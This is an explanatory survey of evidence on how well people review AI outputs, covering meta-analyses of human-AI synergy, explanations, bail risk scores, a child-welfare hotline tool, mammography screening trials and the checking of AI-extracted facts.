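*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reports results from seven sets of medical decisions. The AI helped correct clinicians' errors in all seven, but synergy appeared in only three: X-rays and two kinds of endoscopy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and the clinicians failed the paper's test for correcting the AI's errors. The problem was therefore in correcting AI errors, but the results don't show whether the clinicians lacked skill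 or those errors were unusually hard to see.

### Choosing an answer and making something

The results also differed by kind of task, and this difference was statistically significant. The combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between options or gave a number (g = −0.27). It did better when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance.

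Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that an AI can do well, which leaves the person to supply the ideas. In most decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each make the whole decision. They suggest giving each the parts it does best, but only three of the 106 experiments fixed such a division in advance:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on the features it used to assess patients, and it then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone.
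- An AI classified some images itself and passed on those where it expected a person to be more confident. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.
- People edited summaries written by an AI. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the unedited summaries and 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

Only the editing task is a review in the sense used here, and it is the only one where the combination did worse than people alone. Editing improved the AI's summaries, but people wrote better ones from scratch. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work is generally better, and their average result could easily be due to chance.

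### What explanations add

Designers often add an explanation to an AI's answer, hoping people will notice when the answer is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect. The reviewed result fell short of the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without them. Telling people how confident the AI was made no significant difference either.

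*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks in which different people worked under each condition. People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who saw an AI's answer without an explanation (g = 0.09). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the benefit of adding an explanation would be less than one percentage point.

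Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because studies with weaker methods reported larger benefits. When Haag excluded studies at high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference, whether it highlighted the features behind the answer, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the answer. The analysis didn't include results for the AI alone, so it can't show whether explanations help people beat the AI.

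Explanations may help under some conditions despite the low average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers of the Vaccaro meta-analysis had a chance to learn. Participants typically had one session of 30 cases, no practice and no way to find out which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies gave participants the right answer after each case.

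| Explanations | Right answer revealed afterwards | Average g against the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Yes | No | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This makes sense if people need to see an AI succeed and fail before they can tell which of its explanations to believe. An explanation might also teach people how the cues relate to the facts, which is the kind of feedback that helped most in Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis.

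The evidence is limited, though. Only 24 results come from experiments with both explanations and feedback, and no study randomly varied whether people got feedback, which Berger and colleagues say is the only way to establish the cause. Many workplaces would also struggle to provide feedback. A radiologist, for example, may wait months to learn whether a report was right, or never learn.

### Experiments with generative AI

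Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older than today's language models. The same three researchers have since built a successor that covers only generative AI and updates itself. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find the papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version has 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis.

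People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from 54 of the 451 experiments, because the rest have no usable score for the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The confidence intervals of the two meta-analyses overlap, so the figures don't show that people have become worse at working with AI.

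These results also cover people who write or program together with an AI, not just people who review its output, and they mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. Automation is another source of error. A model from another developer checked the extracted numbers for 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but the researchers describe their own checks as small.

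*AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone. Haag's results suggest caution, because that comparison can't separate the value of the explanation from the value of the AI's answer. Experiments that explain the AI's answers may also differ from the others in their tasks or models.

In medicine, the pooled evidence on language models is much weaker. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a model. Only two could be pooled on diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the result is compatible with a large drop in accuracy as well as a large gain. Broader scores for diagnosis and management, also pooled from two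 studies, were 4.9 percentage points higher with a model.

The main comparison there did not test the AI alone. In studies that did, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, similarly found across 52 clinical studies of medical AI in general that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely achieved full complementarity.

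*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Those who could use a language model named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the rest. For one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got it right and none of those without it did, so the students with the model are unlikely to have been checking its answer against a diagnosis of their own. The trial shows that access to the model helped, but without results for the model alone, it doesn't show whether the students added anything.

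### Trials with all three scores

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, with or without access to GPT-4. The score covered the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the design, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the score for the model alone.

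*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* made a similar comparison on just five cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested people with two forms of assistance, one generated by the model Sonnet and the other by Gemini. The table gives its results for one dataset of 717 items.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
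| Diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 29.0 points | 33.8 points | 33.6 points |
| 717 items, Sonnet | 46.1% | 53.4% | 50.2% |
| 717 items, Gemini | 46.1% | 48.8% | 44.7% |

In every row, the AI alone did better than the person alone, and the combination never beat the AI. This fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. The gap between the combination and the AI varies, however. In the traditional Chinese medicine test, physicians with AI scored almost the same as the AI alone, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

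In Goh's trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored two points higher than those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They could consult the model but weren't automatically shown its full answer to each case. Some of the 16-point gap between the physicians and GPT-4 may therefore come from physicians who didn't consult it or asked it less useful questions, rather than from physicians who read a right answer and rejected it. A trial that showed every physician the model's full answer could separate these causes.

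Of the 717 items, Sonnet got many wrong that unaided people got right. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to take would have scored 70.4%, compared with 53.4% for Sonnet alone. No real reviewer has that knowledge, and the realistic maximum is much lower.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

One recent experiment, on default judgments, came closer to synergy. A court issues a default judgment in favour of the person suing when the other side never responds. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check whether the claim meets the legal requirements. The court handles up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

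*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a request for default judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

They then built an AI assistant on GPT-4.1. For each of seven legal requirements, it recommends an answer and links to the supporting passages in the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the reviews were by students who saw the assistant's recommendations. Three trained research assistants checked each case, and the majority answer was treated as correct.

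| Accuracy | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The experiment shows augmentation, because students with the assistant were clearly more accurate than students alone. They were also about 26% faster. Synergy is uncertain, because students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

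Accuracy is a poor measure of the benefit here because defects were rare. Each group made 1,428 checks (204 case reviews with seven requirements each), and only 89 of them involved a defect. Approving everything unread would have been 93.8% accurate, about the same as the students with the assistant.

| | Student alone | Student with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
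| Sound requirements wrongly faulted, out of 1,339 | about 144 | about 76 |

Most of the improvement came from students making fewer false objections. Six of the eight extra defects they found involved the same requirement, that the request must match the original complaint. For a defendant, finding those defects could matter more than all the avoided false objections, because it reduces what the court orders the defendant to pay.

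Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI may help most where people can check an answer faster than they could find it themselves. A student looking for the date of the last payment may need to search dozens of pages, but can confirm the assistant's date by opening one page. This could explain why citations seem to have worked better here than explanations usually do. However, no group saw the recommendations without citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed.

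Students who saw a wrong recommendation caught it most of the time, though they still accepted some in cases that unaided students got right. Court staff may behave differently because they have more experience but less than half the time per case, and a hurried attorney may be less likely to open the cited page.

### What the averages hide

In the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflects something other than sampling error, such as differences between tasks, people and tools. The combination beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 results that scored decisions by accuracy. The average synergy of −0.23 is therefore a weak basis for predicting how a particular hospital or court will do.

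The shortfall varied partly with the form of the answer. It was largest when people gave a number (−0.81) and smaller when they answered yes or no (−0.53), and there was no clear shortfall when they chose among categories (0.11). This may be because a person can make a good number slightly worse in every case, while a correct category stays correct unless they replace it. But tasks with numbers also tended to use different data and AI, so the form of the answer may not be the cause.

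The average improved from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from early 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of progress, which may have come from researchers paying more attention to designing for synergy. The −0.35 in *AutoAnalysis* gives little reason to think the trend has continued.

Online crowdworkers, who had no professional stake in the task, supplied 164 of the 370 results. The shortfall was 0.29 for them and 0.14 for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. In the newer analysis, crowdworkers gained significantly less from AI than other participants. The averages may therefore understate what professionals can achieve, though the physicians in Goh's trial show that professional training doesn't guarantee better results.

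The AI's error rate was often artificial too. In 65 of the 370 results, researchers pretended that an AI was giving the advice. Others came from experiments with real models that were far less accurate than a tool an organisation would buy, which can create synergy that wouldn't occur in practice. For instance, people with the bird-identifying AI would reach 90% accuracy if they corrected 76% of its wrong answers and changed 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At the same rates, with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would reach 94%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

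Vaccaro and colleagues also say that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when they lower average accuracy. They recommend scores that account for how serious different errors are, the time taken and the money spent. Where the law or ethics rules out letting the AI decide alone, they think the combined result should be compared with the person alone.

Another objection to judging review against the better of the person and the AI is practical, since an organisation may not know which is better. Suppose a company has equal numbers of hotel reviews and bird images to judge and must use one arrangement for both. Its average accuracy would be 68% with people alone, 73% with the AI alone and 79.5% with people reviewing the AI's answers. If it first tested all three arrangements on a sample of each task, it could let the AI judge the hotel reviews alone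 and have people review its answers on the birds, which would raise the average to 81.5%.

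## Evidence from courts, public agencies and cancer screening

Most experiments on human review test people on cases whose true answers the researchers already know. In courts and public agencies, the decision itself often prevents anyone from learning the true answer. A judge can find out that she was wrong to release someone before trial, but when she detains someone, she never learns whether that person would have offended if released.

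### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Suppose a judge decided 1,000 bail cases without a risk score, and researchers later worked out what the score would have recommended. The judge released 800 people, and the score would also have released 800, but not exactly the same people.

| | People | Would offend if released |
|---|---|---|
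| Judge released, score would release | 700 | 90 |
| Judge released, score would detain | 100 | 30 |
| Judge detained, score would release | 100 | Unknown |
| Judge detained, score would detain | 100 | Unknown |

Of the 800 people the judge released, 120 offended, or 15%. Following the score would have meant releasing the first and third groups, but the judge detained the third, so nobody knows how many of them would have offended. If researchers leave that group out, the score's rate is 90 in 700, or 12.9%, which looks better than the judge's. But she may have detained those people for a good reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. If 50 of them would have offended, the score's true rate is 17.5%. Depending on that number, the rate could be anywhere from 11.3% to 23.8%.

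Review has the same problem. If the judge detains more people after she starts seeing the score, fewer people will offend while on release, whether or not the extra detentions were necessary. Comparing her record before and after could make the score look useful even if it only made her stricter.

Random assignment solves part of this. If a court shows judges the score in a random half of cases, harmless people should be about equally common in both halves, even though nobody can count them all. So if judges release 680 harmless people per 1,000 cases without the score and 700 with it, they detain about 20 fewer harmless people with it. Researchers can also count how many released people offend in each half. Together these figures show how many more or fewer mistakes judges make with the score, but not the total number. For decisions based on the score alone, they give only a range, because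 the judge still makes every decision.

Researchers can also use differences between judges to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released. When each case goes to whichever judge is on duty, lenient and strict judges see similar groups of people. If one judge releases almost everyone, the behaviour of those released therefore shows roughly how the whole group would behave, including people a stricter judge would detain. If no judge releases everyone, researchers have to extend the trend across judges to full release, and the result depends on that trend continuing.

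### A risk score in Wisconsin bail hearings

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which frees a person on a written promise to return to court. Some people given cash bail pay it and go free, so the hidden outcome here is how those given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

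The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violent crime. A formula then recommends a signature bond or cash bail. If the case number ended in an even digit, court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the person's record. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job and family.

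*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone. It uses 1,891 cases, about 40% of the full trial, so the results are provisional. The table combines its counts with figures on new crime from Imai and colleagues, who used a slightly earlier version of the data.

| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with score (948 cases) |
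|---|---|---|
| Gave a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Agreed with the score's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |

The score changed some decisions, since agreement with it rose by almost six percentage points, but it did not significantly change accuracy. The last two rows imply about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases with the score. On a simple calculation, the margin of error is about seven mistakes per 100 cases in either direction, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The same judge also decided cases with and without the score, so anything the judge learned from it in even-numbered cases could have carried over to the others and made the difference look smaller.

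The score alone appeared to do worse than the judge, mainly because it was harsher. When the judge did not see the score, it would have recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set cash bail in 25%. Researchers can compare the two despite the hidden outcomes, for example on violent crime. In 195 cases, the judge gave a signature bond where the score would have recommended cash bail. About 5% of people went on to be charged with or arrested for a violent crime, so the judge was probably right in about 185 of these cases and the score in about ten. In another 89 cases, the judge set cash bail where the score would not have. Even if the score was right in all 89, it would have made about 86 more mistakes than the judge.

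This way of counting treats an unnecessary cash bail and a missed violent crime as equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly better unless a missed violent crime was treated as at least about three times as bad. At those higher weights, which many people would consider reasonable, the data did not clearly favour either the judge or the score. They also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. This result is weak evidence about newer models or models that can read the police account.

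### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Each of the 62 judges received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and the factors behind the scores. The report also gave details the algorithm didn't use, such as a full description of the charges and, in some cases, a warning that the person threatened a victim or witness. Judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing.

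The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Judges may override the algorithm only because they prefer to release more or fewer people than its designers do. To remove that difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of people, the researchers estimated how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. They used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes, and counted both missed court dates and new arrests as misconduct.

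| | Result |
|---|---|
| Misconduct among people the judges released | 15.9% |
| Estimated misconduct if judges had released everyone | 14.7% |
| Average increase over the algorithm at the same release rate | 2.4 percentage points |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% |
| Judges who did worse than releasing people at random | 69% |

The results depend heavily on how researchers estimate what detained people would have done if released. If researchers allowed for every possibility, from all of them behaving well to all of them offending, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The comparison with random release is less certain than the one with the algorithm. Its 69% has a standard error of 14 points, and its 14.7% is close to the judges' actual 15.9%, given a standard error of one point.

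Judges' release rates ran from just over 70% to more than 95%. Among judges with the same release rate, defendants' misconduct rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for a judge at the 90th percentile of misconduct than for one at the 10th. Luck alone doesn't explain this gap, because judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

Only one judge in ten beat the algorithm, so the broken-leg defence of overrides held for only a few judges. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a likely stronger and a likely weaker group. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for people with similar records, but they seemed to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while weaker judges said they gave more weight to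 demographic factors such as race. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group.

These results don't necessarily contradict those from Wisconsin, where the judge did better than the score alone. The Wisconsin comparison used the score's own recommendations, which were strict, while Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. In signal detection terms, the Wisconsin result largely reflects response bias, while Angelova and colleagues' comparison is closer to a test of sensitivity. A score can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still recommend bail for too many of them. The Wisconsin judge also had the police account and sometimes heard from the defence, while the judges in the other study relied mainly on a standard report.

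Neither study shows that seeing a score makes judges more accurate. In the mid-Atlantic city, every judge saw the recommendations, so there was no comparison with unaided judges, who might have done better or worse. In *Man and machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

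### Faulty scores on a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test of how people review a predictive tool's scores. Staff on the county's hotline decide whether reports of possible child abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses official records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. The tool shows a score from 1 to 20, and if the predicted risk of placement is high enough, staff must get a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

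For some time, the tool calculated some of its inputs wrongly, for example by entering zero where a family had a record. Many scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. The table covers calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

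| Displayed score | Sent for investigation | Families offered services after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Too low because of the fault | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Staff saw similar scores in both rows but investigated twice as often when the score was too low. Investigators then opened a case for more of those families, which suggests that staff had good reason to worry about them. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of calls that the tool had wrongly marked as needing a supervisor's approval, compared with at most 34% of those it had marked correctly.

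Staff could have achieved some of this by ignoring the tool and judging each call directly, since they heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. But they did not ignore it completely, because the share of the highest-risk calls they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. They seem to have used the score without letting it replace their own reading of the records.

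The study supports a narrower claim than "people catch AI errors", though. A wrong score here is one that differs from what the tool would have shown with correct data. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and the study doesn't show that staff could recognise those. The figures on services also have the selective labels problem, because the county gets this information about a family's needs only if staff order an investigation. These staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who learn it with a score on the screen would check the records equally well.

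### What radiologists saw in two screening programmes

Breast screening studies are larger and eventually provide better evidence about mistakes, because a cancer that radiologists miss may cause symptoms before the next screening (an *interval cancer*). But screening programmes use AI in several ways at once, so a result for "radiologists with AI" may be weak evidence of how well radiologists review AI outputs.

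| | PRAIM, Germany | MASAI, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 461,818 | 105,934 |
| Use of AI | Radiologists chose case by case | Random assignment |
| Before reading | A "normal" tag on examinations the AI found clearly unsuspicious | An AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images |
| Help with the images | An alert and a marked region, only after a radiologist had judged a highly suspicious examination normal | Marks on suspicious findings |
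| Comparison | Two radiologists without AI | Two radiologists without AI |

In PRAIM, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and if either found something suspicious, a conference decided whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

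The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer (6.4 and 6.0), and the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4). Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several methods of adjustment, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed adjustment.

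PRAIM also recorded what happened when radiologists and the AI disagreed. These figures cover the AI group.

| | AI alert after a "normal" reading | AI tag of "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 2,233 | 154,891 |
| Treated as suspicious | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

The alert is a clear example of review, because the radiologist had to accept or reject it. Radiologists accepted about half of the alerts, and 38% of the recalls that followed led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say the programme would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right, because those alerts did not lead to further tests, but later follow-up should help.

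Going against a "normal" tag was much less productive. It found 20 cancers but led to nearly 1,900 unnecessary recalls, or one cancer for every 95 recalls. Not all of these recalls were deliberate overrides, because often only one of the two radiologists had seen the tag. If the programme had let every "normal" tag stand, the adjusted increase in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15% instead of 2.5%.

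MASAI assigned women at random, so it avoids the problem of radiologists choosing their cases. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University reports that the AI also marked suspicious findings.

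*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
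| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to check that using AI would not lead to many more interval cancers, and there was no such increase. Interval cancers fell slightly, which could be due to chance. The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers might have appeared at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. We can't tell which because they were treated, just as we can't tell whether someone who was detained would have offended. The share found at screening also rose for invasive cancers, which is somewhat reassuring because early growths that haven't spread into nearby tissue are less likely to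 become dangerous.

MASAI is good evidence for the whole arrangement, but it can't show how much of the gain came from review. The AI's marks may have helped radiologists notice cancers, or radiologists may have looked harder at examinations with high scores. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone. The Korean study AI-STREAM is closer to a test of review alone, because one radiologist read each examination with or without AI support. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. According to the systematic review, results from the screening trials should not be averaged because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

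Some of the best evidence on AI working alone comes from old mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, while the first radiologist detected 43.7% and correctly cleared 95.2%. This suggests that AI could be at least as good as one radiologist, but nobody reviewed its answers in this comparison.

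### How professional work differs from an experiment

People in laboratory tasks usually have no information that the tool lacks. In professional work they often do, and, as with the sales planners, its value depends on whether they can tell how much it should change the answer. A hotline worker who sees a police record that the tool did not count knows that the score is too low. A judge who learns that a defendant is homeless has to guess how much this changes the risk, and most of the 62 judges seem to have guessed badly.

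Professionals also have to answer for their decisions. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found in a natural experiment with bail judges that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that mistakes have less serious consequences for a judge who can point to a recommendation if a release goes wrong. A judge may therefore accept a recommendation without being more confident that it is right.

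More scrutiny doesn't necessarily make people better reviewers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Releasing someone who then commits a violent crime can damage a judge's campaign, while an unnecessary detention rarely makes the news.

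Judges get similarly lopsided feedback, because only mistaken releases come to light. In the mid-Atlantic city, weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that case gave them almost no information about the next defendant.

How good a result is also depends on the workload. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal", 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert, and 99 seconds on those with an alert. Some of this difference would exist without AI, because clear images are quicker to read, and the study could not measure reading times in the group read without AI. In MASAI, AI reduced the reading workload by 44% while radiologists found more cancers.

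The number of investigators limited how many hotline calls the county could investigate. Staff sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after the county introduced the tool, probably because it was already at that limit. An unnecessary investigation could therefore take the place of one that another child needed, and researchers miss this harm when they score each call separately.

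## Reviewing long drafts, code and answers the reviewer could not have produced

A radiologist who reviews a tool's reading of a scan could have read the scan herself, so it makes sense to compare her accuracy when reviewing with her accuracy when unaided. That comparison is much less useful when someone reviews a 60-page report, a thousand lines of code or a proof in a field they never studied.

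Often the reviewer has no unaided score to compare with. A manager who can't program couldn't write a billing system, but she might notice that the finished one charges customers twice. An expert could write the system, but her program would differ from the AI's in more than the number of mistakes. A long output can also be right in 200 places and wrong in three, and its worst fault may be an omission, like the missing allergy in the discharge letter. Researchers therefore mostly compare ways of reviewing by how many faults people find and how long they take.

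### Is checking easier than producing?

People often defend review by saying that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is true of some outputs. A mathematician may spend years looking for a proof that a colleague can check in a week, because each line only has to follow from the lines before it. A figure with a page reference, like the payment dates in the default judgments, is also quick to check.

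Unlike a gap in a proof, an omission from a summary can't be found by reading the summary alone. Suppose an AI summarises a 60-page contract in ten sentences. Checking those sentences against the contract might take a reviewer ten minutes, and all ten could be correct. But to find out that the summary leaves out a penalty clause, she has to read the contract, which is most of the work of writing a summary herself.

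Being good at answering questions doesn't make someone good at checking answers. Bui and Mai (2026) give an example in *Who Should Verify?*, though their reviewers were AI models, not people. Two models each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were right.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
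|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

An organisation choosing a reviewer by the first score would have had no reason to prefer either model, but one improved the answers and the other made them worse.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how long errors take to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. A share q of drafts contains a defect, which takes κ minutes to find on average, so the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing it takes R minutes, while missing it costs somebody c minutes later. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft contains a defect the reviewer hasn't found is q·e^(−V/κ). Another minute is worth spending only while that chance is greater than:

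κ ÷ (c − R)

In Lijo's example, a defect takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to sort out if nobody catches it, so the limit is 0.85%. The table applies the formula to four cases.

| | Minutes of checking | Drafts with a missed defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of drafts defective | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 2% defective | 4.3 | 0.85% |
| 10% defective, errors twice as quick to find | 7.9 | 0.42% |
| 10% defective, but the reviewer believes 1% | 0.8 | 8.5% |

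The more accurate AI in the second row saves eight minutes per draft, but just as many defects get through, because the reviewer stops checking at the same level of risk. Making errors easier to find saves time and halves the number she misses. The reviewer who trusts the AI too much finishes fastest and misses ten times as many defects.

Lijo has not tested this on people. In an experiment, an AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief when it was told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

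The model also assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the defect. This is reasonable for a wrong figure that she can check against its source, but not for the missing penalty clause if she never opens the contract, or for a fault in code she doesn't understand.

### Checking facts that an AI has extracted

Companies and researchers increasingly use AI to pull facts out of documents into a table, which a person then checks. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what the checker should see beside each answer. They gave 162 members of the public 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals, and made about 30% of them wrong. According to one article, feeding predators had cut attacks on the nests of a Scottish bird from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that feeding had led to a 70% drop in predator sightings.

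A third of the participants could open the whole article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that search software ranked most relevant, and the rest saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns below follow from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
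|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and people in all three groups felt equally sure of their judgements. But people who saw explanations caught far fewer errors, which the accuracy score partly hides because they also rejected hardly any right answers.

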